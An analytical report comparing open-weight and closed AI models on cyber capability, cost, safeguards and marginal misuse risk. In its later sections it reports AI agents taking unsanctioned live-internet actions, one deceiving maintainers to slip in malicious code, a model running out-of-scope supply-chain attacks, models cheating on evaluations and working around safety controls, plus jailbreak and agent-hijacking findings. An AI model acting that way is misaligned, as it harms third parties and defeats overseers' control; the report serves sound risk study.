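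AISI's earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had already estimated a lag of five to seven months in June. AISI thinks its set-up slightly understates the open models' capabilities, since it made no special effort to maximise their performance, and it warns against extending the result beyond cyber.

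A lag of a few months can mean a very large difference in ability when closed models have just made a big jump. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. By July the leading closed models were even further ahead. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI's charts show GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 almost completing the attack on which GLM-5.2 stalled.

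### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026) placed Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading US models. On the simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 in AISI's April test. If the conditions were the same, K3's lag on this task was about five months.

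ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 Chrome flaws, produced a similar ranking. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches on the way to a full takeover. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32%, while the top US models averaged 76%. K3 achieved no full takeovers, while the US models averaged 20 of 41.

K3 finished the simulated attack in one of its ten runs. GPT-5.5 had finished it in three of ten, but ten runs are too few to tell the two apart. The gap is clearer on ExploitBench. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from two weeks earlier, reports scores of 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Scores are only roughly comparable across reports, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in that report and 24% in the joint one, but K3 trails both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview by more than that difference.

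GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, came closer to the leading closed models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* and concluded that open models of similar ability "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56.

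These are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. If every attempt were independent, the 90% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +5 percentage points, and the two models would pass an equivalence test with a six-point margin. That is much stronger evidence of a tie than ten runs each could give. But 410 attempts at 41 flaws probably means ten tries at each, and tries at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger. The count also doesn't show how many different flaws each model can exploit, since fifty successes could come from five flaws exploited every time or from thirty exploited occasionally.

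Anthropic's result comes from one test, and the company has an interest in the debate because a capable open-weight rival strengthens its case for mandatory testing. Irregular, an AI security research firm, found a wider gap, though against a newer closed model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the firm's best result for an openly available model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges in the suite the firm used for long attacks.

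Some of GLM-5.3's success may come from memory. In a separate test of finding flaws, the firm Irregular told the model not to reproduce code it remembered, but it did so anyway. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. A model that remembers a published repair can locate the flaw without analysing anything, but this doesn't help it find unknown flaws. ExploitBench also uses published flaws, so memory could raise the scores of both open and closed models there. Memory can't explain all of GLM-5.3's success, though, because the model, working with Anthropic's researchers, found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

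A November test again showed a narrow gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of reporting by WIRED, describes two simulated company networks built by the evaluation firm Vals. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives, and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only through a restricted programme, completed 81%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model completed 21. The overall gap is smaller, so the two must have scored about the same on the easier network.

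Whether any open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 depends on how many skills are compared. GLM-5.3 nearly tied Mythos Preview at building exploits for known flaws, in a test run by Mythos Preview's developer. None of these studies showed an open-weight model equal to either closed model at all three of finding flaws, building exploits and carrying out long attacks.

### Why the estimates differ

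The overall estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails appear to conflict. CAISI put it about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's cyber index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The two estimates may differ because they count back from different dates. Four months before GLM-5.3's release in late August is late April, shortly after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, describe Epoch AI's finding as "today's" best open model matching the top closed models of six to seven months ago. Six to seven months before 23 October is late March or April, which nearly agrees with the other estimate. They disagree if Epoch AI's lag is counted from the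 August release, because that puts the matching closed models in January or February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

Epoch AI found that open models have trailed the leading closed models in general capability by an average of four months since January 2026, or about eight points on its index. An earlier version of the estimate was three months and seven points. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, got a similar lag of 4.4 months by fitting trends to METR's 50% time horizons.

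| Source | Test | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | All benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| The Straits Times, citing CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
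| Epoch AI | General index | Leading open models since January | 4 months on average |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla | Length of task | Open models generally | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leading models in cyber than overall, while Epoch AI's figures show the opposite for this year's open models. Differences in the tests probably explain much of this disagreement. CAISI's overall score gives weight to PortBench, where GLM-5.2 got 42% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on programming, but it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test. Epoch AI's cyber index includes newer exploit-building tests, on which Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier models.

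CAISI also compares American models with Chinese ones, while AISI and Epoch AI compare closed models with open ones. In 2026 the two groupings are nearly the same because the strongest open models are Chinese, but they can differ, and the lag varies among open models. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December, was 175 days behind at release on Raschka's measure, nearly three times as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

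### Price and hardware

A gap in ability matters less to a user who can make many cheap attempts. AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, one 100-million-token run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. AISI ran the open models on other companies' services, so actual costs may differ. In the Vals test, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

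DeepSeek's low price for repeated text probably explains much of the difference on long runs, because a model working through a long attack repeatedly rereads its earlier steps. In CAISI's spring price comparison, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input but $0.0145 per million, 120 times less, for input its service had recently processed.

An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help if success is partly luck, but they help little if the model stops at the same step every time, as a model that lacks a necessary skill will tend to do.

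The cost gap between open-weight and closed models is smaller when the closed model is a cheap one. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability and price, which scored 749 points to V4 Pro's 800. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. AISI's comparison used Anthropic's most expensive line of models at the time, so the 45-fold difference in cost per task includes the premium Anthropic charged for a leading model as well as any saving from open weights.

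Being able to download a model also doesn't mean being able to run it. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration Mozilla lists for serving it uses at least 64 specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. Someone can avoid needing the hardware by renting time on another company's service, but that company can then see the requests and close the account. An attacker who wants the privacy of open weights may have to settle for a much weaker model, which lags by longer than any figure in the table.

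### What could narrow or widen the gap

Whether the lag is growing or shrinking depends on the measure. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four. Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

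Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year. There is reason to doubt this, because some of the open developers' speed comes from following methods that others have already found.

Distillation is one way to follow that path, because a closed model's answers give the follower worked examples that would be costly to produce from scratch. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are helping to supply the data. If so, blocking extraction should widen the gap, but the size of the effect depends on how quickly the Chinese companies could replace the lost data.

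Distillation may also leave a model weak in specific areas. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as an explanation for K3's poor cyber results. This is plausible because a closed model that refuses to write exploits produces few examples to copy, so a model trained on its outputs could improve at programming and mathematics while falling behind on attacks. K3 fits this pattern, with a general lag of about three months and no full takeovers on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 doesn't, at least in CAISI's results, which place it closer to the leaders in cyber than overall.

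According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the gains to further training. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what succeeds. Cyber tasks suit this method because a computer can immediately check whether an exploit works. In Anthropic's test of 100 randomly chosen exploit tasks, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved none, while GLM-5.3, released about two months after GLM-5.2, solved four.

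Z.ai improved without a larger base model, which complicates the argument that a shortage of chips will keep Chinese developers behind. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and training a much larger base model takes many of them. However, reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing power, and its gains may shrink after a while if the base model stays the same. Chip limits probably matter more for repeating a jump like that of spring 2026 than for catching up in the months between such jumps, though one pair of models is weak evidence for this. Chips also affect how many people can run an open model.

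Developers of closed models can change the measured gap by restricting access to their best models. A count like Raschka's leaves out Mythos Preview, which makes the lag look shorter. Restricted models also give rivals fewer outputs to learn from, which may keep the real lag longer. A government that looked only at public releases could conclude that the gap was closing while open models were falling further behind the best closed model, public or not.

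### Biology

The evidence on biology is much thinner. AISI's study covers only cyber, and the institute says its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes science tests that mix biology with physics and chemistry. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Mythos Preview 92.9% and GPT-5.5 95.5%. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-style problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, Mythos Preview 83.0% and GPT-5.5 79.0%. GPQA Diamond is close to saturated, so little can be concluded from a small gap on it, and neither test measures whether a model could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen.

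CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. The test scored compliance and detail but did not check whether the answers were correct. The result shows that GLM-5.2's safeguards restrict its answers less, but does not measure the model's ability.

The lag in cyber skills is a poor guide to the lag in biology. A model can practise exploits thousands of times in software with instant feedback, but laboratory work takes days or weeks per attempt, and much of the practical knowledge is not written down. The training that improved GLM-5.3 in two months may therefore do less for biology. The gap could be smaller than in cyber for knowledge found in textbooks and papers, because open developers can train on the same literature as closed ones.

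## Why equally capable models can carry different risks

In Anthropic's test, the open-weight GLM-5.3 built working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Ability is only one of several things that determine how much harm a release does, whereas the argument for equal treatment assumes that models with similar abilities pose similar risks.

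### The parts of expected harm

People can misuse a model, and a model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. A simple sum covers both:

expected harm = (N × s × u × D) + H

N is the number of attempts people make to use the model for harm, s is the share of those attempts that get past its safeguards, u is the uplift, and D is the average damage when an attack succeeds. H is the harm the model causes unprompted. Capability mainly affects u, but it also affects D when a stronger model makes a worse kind of attack possible. N and s depend more on who can access the model, what it costs to run and how well its safeguards work.

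In the earlier example, a model's help raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 30%. If there are 1,000 attempts, a model with strong safeguards helps with only 20 of them, while an open-weight copy of the same model helps with all 1,000.

| Release | Attempts that get help | Uplift | Extra successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, strong safeguards | 20 | 20 points | 4 |
| Open-weight copy, same capability | 1,000 | 20 points | 200 |
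| Weaker open-weight model | 1,000 | 2 points | 20 |

If each successful attack does the same damage, the open-weight copy adds 50 times as much harm as the closed version, although the two are equally capable. Even the much weaker open-weight model adds five times as much as the closed version. The total number of successful attacks differs less, at 104 with the closed version and 300 with the open-weight copy, because a tenth of the attempts would succeed without any model.

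The multiplication treats the factors as independent, which isn't quite right. People who get past strong safeguards are probably more skilled than average, so they may need the model less and do more damage when they succeed. N also changes if attackers can switch to a model that is easier to misuse.

DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini resemble the first two rows. They are about equally capable overall, and CAISI gave both 32% on a set of difficult cyber challenges, though it estimated V4 Pro's result from a sample. OpenAI can filter and monitor how people use its model, but DeepSeek can't do this for downloaded copies of V4 Pro. Both models scored well below GPT-5.5, which got 71% on the same challenges. If neither gives an attacker much uplift, the harm may still be small even when multiplied by 50.

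Capability tests rarely measure uplift directly. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI acknowledges that a real attacker would also have to get into the network and avoid detection. The two models were equally successful, but a median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The same budget buys about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model, which raises N even where ability looks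 equal.

### One model in two versions

Fable and Mythos come closest to a controlled comparison, because Anthropic makes each pair from one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the successors of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Any difference in risk between them must therefore come from the safeguards and from who has access.

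Everyone can use Fable 5.1, which has added safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. When Anthropic published the card on 1 September, it offered this access for the life sciences and planned a programme for cybersecurity "in the near future". Claude Security, an Anthropic product that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for people to review. Every customer on the Enterprise plan can use it. In terms of the sum above, Fable's classifiers lower s, vetting lowers N, and Claude Security narrows what customers can ask the model to do.

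Anthropic can change these limits without retraining the model. It lets all Fable 5.1 users look for flaws in source code, as it does with Claude Opus 5, but it kept a wide safety margin elsewhere because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyber tasks than Fable 5. The new classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they trigger more often than Opus 5's.

Safeguards make an especially large difference in biology. Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1 has the same ability, and an ordinary user's access to it depends on whether the safeguards work. Anthropic, the model's developer, has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

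### How readily models help with harmful requests

Models from different developers also differ in how often they help with harmful requests. CAISI has compared Chinese and US models several times, but its recent reports contain little that measures this directly. In their July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. They did not report how often it made such attempts, and they tested the US models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, so the assessment doesn't compare K3's safeguards with those of the US models. On CAISI's sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 was less restricted than the American models, but the spring evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured only capability and cost.

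In a September 2025 evaluation, CAISI sent models overtly malicious requests along with a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely, on average, as those built on the US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their user's task. Checks on users would not catch this kind of misuse, because the attacker isn't the user.

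These results have limits beyond their age. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the vendors' services. This is unlikely to be true of closed models such as GPT-5, but for DeepSeek it means the test left out any filter the company may run on its own service. One of the four US models was gpt-oss, which is open-weight, so CAISI compared models by country rather than comparing open models with closed ones. Even when a model responds to a malicious request, the response may not be useful.

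In a spring 2025 competition, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents built on 22 models. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that the organisers found little connection between a model's capability and its security. Attack success rates ranged from 1.5% to 6.7%, and Anthropic's models held up best, including the small, older Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many of the attacks tried to make an agent break its own rules, for example by revealing private data, which is different from getting help with a weapon. Still, if resistance to attack doesn't come with capability, two equally capable models can have quite different values of s.

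*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks, most built on known flaws in real software. Each task had three separate requests: find and explain a flaw, demonstrate that it is real, and turn it into a working attack. Three security experts rated each demonstration by how far it would take someone towards an attack. The main analysis counts the explanations and the less dangerous demonstrations as safe (587 requests) and the rest as risky (703).

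Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request. The three open-weight models each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests, and GLM-5.3 refused none. On the risky requests that the researchers could check automatically, the open-weight models succeeded 59% to 64% of the time. The other two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 41% and 22%. Closed models can therefore differ widely from each other on this measure, as well as from open ones.

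Developers' filters, or an automatic switch to a weaker model, accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, rather than the models themselves. These safeguards are part of the service, so they would not apply to someone running stolen or published weights. The ten refusals by Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo V2.6 Pro also came from a filter, added by the company hosting the model. That filter would not affect someone running MiMo on their own hardware.

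The filters are also crude. The five closed models that refused everything risky also refused 28% to 62% of the safe requests. Claude Opus 4.8 refused the less dangerous demonstrations more often (93%) than the more dangerous ones (76%). In July, after AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with US frontier models. Their guardrails hindered the analysis, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The expected-harm calculation includes what safeguards prevent but leaves out how they hinder defenders.

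Models respond differently when users explain why they want something. Saebo and colleagues took 50 of the tasks and added an introduction in which the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment, working on a security team, testing a client's systems with permission, or running a benchmark. Three of the five models they tested this way barely changed. Claude Opus 5.5 became more cautious. It still refused every risky request, and its compliance with safe ones fell from 53% to as little as 37%. GPT-5.6 Terra became less cautious, and its refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to 20.8% when the user claimed to be a student.

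By those figures, an attacker who added a single sentence that nobody can check would raise their success rate with GPT-5.6 Terra from about 45% to 79%. Opus 5.5 shifted the other way, so honest users who explained themselves got less help. A regulator who compared the two models only on requests without stated context would miss both effects. The sample is small, with one attempt per request, so the size of the shifts is uncertain, but their opposite directions are less doubtful. Anthropic has reported a related weakness in Mythos 5.1, which accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

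### What models do unprompted

A model could cause harm even if its developer refused every malicious user. The risk also depends on the model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do unprompted, as distinct from what it can do. Propensity matters most when a model works for hours as an agent with access to real systems.

In late July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and deceived people to win approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

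The comparison of 17 with two needs the number of runs. Mythos 5 had 43 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, so the difference in opportunity was modest. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs with at least one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 (3%) |

A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and files an earlier one had left behind. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its limits. If Mythos 5 got the faulty prompt more often, that would explain part of the gap, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. OpenAI adds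 that the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how agents could use the open internet.

The result suggests that Mythos 5 was more inclined to overstep than GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two were close in ability on AISI's simulated attack, "The Last Ones". This is one evaluation, and AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. In earlier AISI tests, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat on cyber evaluations more often than Mythos Preview, which comes from the same developer as Mythos 5. The rates were 12.6% and 7.8% of runs, as Axios reported in July. Every model cheated in some runs, and AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

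In September AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with no live systems, again with the cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people then install) against targets outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The older models never asked. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, so the 29.2% figure probably overstates what Astra would do under close supervision.

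The three models are not equally capable, and completing an attack depends on a model's skill as well as its propensity to attack. A weaker model might try as often as a stronger one but fail more. AISI's figures for completed attacks can't separate skill from propensity, so the gap between the models is weaker evidence of a difference in propensity than it appears. AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation, since a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently from one that believes its targets are real.

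OpenAI's own tests ranked the same models in the opposite order. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In simulated browsing and office work, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. Both sets of results could be accurate. Training a model to avoid the failures seen in a known incident may remove those failures but leave related ones, and AISI's scenarios may have caught some of these. Propensity seems to depend so much on the situation that a single rate for a model is of limited use.

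For an ordinary customer, H also depends on the safeguards. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they are the same underlying model, but Fable's cyber classifiers can also block attacks the model begins on its own. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards exist partly to block what Astra did. Developers can also add monitoring. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, when used internally, worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, usually to finish a task the user had set. A rate just below 0.01% would still mean almost a thousand cases in ten million completions. Anthropic has raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

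Restricting public access leaves part of this risk in place. The summer incident happened during testing, before any customer was involved, and AISI warns of harm from capable agents working inside laboratories and among privileged users. A model with no public users can therefore have an H above zero even if its N is zero.

### Why open release cannot be undone

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can never again change N or s for the copies that others hold. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training. In AISI's tests of open-weight models, safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but a few repeated attempts got past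 the refusal.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. This protection stays with the weights because it limits the ability itself. In October 2026, AISI reported on its blog that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but might not last if someone trained the models further. A determined group with the right data might restore the missing knowledge.

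Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, which matters because evaluations before release miss some of what a model can do. AISI has repeatedly found that models do more with larger budgets, and users keep building better software around them. If a closed model turns out to help with a dangerous task nobody tested, its developer can add a filter, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change copies people have already downloaded, and a corrected version only helps if people choose to use it. A government that restricts a model unnecessarily can lift the restriction later, though it can't give back what users lost in the meantime.

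The harm from an open release can decrease over time. A published model that can exploit today's software becomes less dangerous as people install security fixes, and its marginal risk falls when better models are freely available. In biology, where countermeasures take years, the danger would last longer. The permanence of open weights is also one of their main benefits. AISI points out that they give users a base that no provider can change or discontinue. By contrast, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June.

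### If safeguards fail sooner or later

One could accept the breakdown of expected harm but object to basing rules on the safeguard term, s. On this view, safeguards eventually fail while capability remains, so a model's current safeguards are a poor guide to its risk next year, and a careful regulator should treat equally capable models alike.

There is good evidence for the first step. In its December 2025 review, AISI said it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. In February 2026 AISI described an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The June US order followed a report of a jailbreak. Safeguards can also act too late. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which a closed model's filter stopped a request only after the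 model had left a working result behind.

A safeguard that eventually fails can still change the expected harm, because failures differ in how much effort they take, how broad they are and how long they last. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier models and several hours in later ones. The extra time deters casual users more than professionals, and the benefit shrinks once someone publishes the jailbreak. Attacks often carried over from one model to another in the 2025 competition, so a jailbreak that took one person hours to find may take the next person no effort.

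The effect of a jailbreak depends on how many kinds of request it opens and how long it works. In the worked example, strong safeguards let through 20 attempts in 1,000. If a narrow jailbreak opens one kind of request in twenty to everybody, and attempts are spread evenly over the kinds, about 69 get through. A universal jailbreak lets through all 1,000 while it works, the same as the open-weight copy. If the developer detects and repairs it within a week, the average over a year is about 39 in 1,000. If that takes three months, the average is 265. Attackers would probably rush to use the jailbreak, so both averages are too low, but the open-weight copy stays at 1,000 all year.

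A developer that doesn't monitor its service, or can't fix a jailbreak quickly, therefore has a weak claim to different treatment. Capability still determines how much harm a model could do if its safeguards fail. Evaluators need to test models with safeguards off to measure that potential harm, and with safeguards on to estimate how often the safeguards will fail.

Safeguards that block most attempts to get a model's help may still do little to prevent a harm that needs to happen only once. Suppose 20 attempts get help with strong safeguards and 1,000 get help without them. If each of these attempts has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 99% with the safeguards and practically 100% without them. If each has only a 0.1% chance, because most people still fail for other reasons, the chance is about 2% with the safeguards and 63% without them.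 The value of safeguards against rare disasters therefore depends heavily on how difficult the task remains for someone who has the model's help, which few published evaluations measure.

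## Whether restricting one model helps when a comparable one is available

Officials usually decide on one model at a time, but attackers can choose among all of them. If a government blocks a model and the attackers it worries about switch to one that serves them equally well, honest users lose access without anyone becoming safer. Anthropic made this kind of argument when it objected to the June order and pointed to GPT-5.5. Supporters of open weights similarly argue that publishing one more model changes little once similar ones are available.

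Both arguments are based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. Their strength depends on how many blocked attackers switch to another model, how much that model helps them, and how soon it becomes available.

### A formula for the benefit

Suppose that N attackers would use model A if they could, and that A raises each one's chance of success by uA. After a restriction, a share s of them switch to model B, which raises their chance by uB, and the others go without help. (In the earlier sum for expected harm, s meant the share of attempts that get past safeguards.) The number of successful attacks that the restriction prevents is

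N × (uA − s × uB)

The table assumes 1,000 attackers and an uplift of 20 percentage points from A. It shows how many attacks restricting A would prevent with three substitutes and three rates of switching. All the inputs are invented.

| Uplift from B | Everyone switches | 70% switch | 40% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| 18 points | 20 | 74 | 128 |
| 2 points | 180 | 186 | 192 |

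If model B helps attackers no more than model A does, restricting A has some benefit unless the two models are equally useful to attackers and every attacker switches to B. When B is nearly as good as A, the size of the benefit depends almost entirely on the share of attackers who switch, but that share hardly matters when B is far behind.

Whether restricting Mythos Preview helps depends on the attacker's task, and the answer changed during 2026. Since late August, attackers who want working exploits for known flaws have been able to use GLM-5.3, which nearly tied Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test. For that task, restricting Mythos Preview now helps mainly against attackers who don't switch. For long attacks on whole networks, restricting the strongest closed models still denies attackers something they can't easily replace, since Irregular found GLM-5.3 well behind GPT-6 Astra there.

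The uplift in the formula has to be what attackers get after safeguards. Suppose A's safeguards stop 98% of attempts, cutting its average uplift from 20 points to 0.4. If half of the attackers who lose access to A move to an unguarded model with an uplift of two points, the result is 1,000 × (0.004 − 0.5 × 0.02) = −6, so the restriction causes six more successful attacks. The effect is probably small in practice, because most attackers who knew about the weaker model would already have chosen it. Still, the example suggests that a government gains little from withdrawing a model whose safeguards work.

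### Who switches

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), gives three conditions under which a second permissive model would add no misuse risk. Attackers must know that the first one exists, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold, based on judgement rather than measurement.

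The awareness condition could fail because dangerous capabilities are often poorly publicised, and an attacker may use the best-known model even if a less famous one would help more. The second condition is least likely to hold when the substitute is an open-weight model, since the attacker has to find or rent the hardware. Kimi K3, which runs on 64 chips, is an extreme case. Both obstacles matter less to a state agency or an established criminal group than to an amateur, so s is probably close to 1 for the attackers who can do the most damage.

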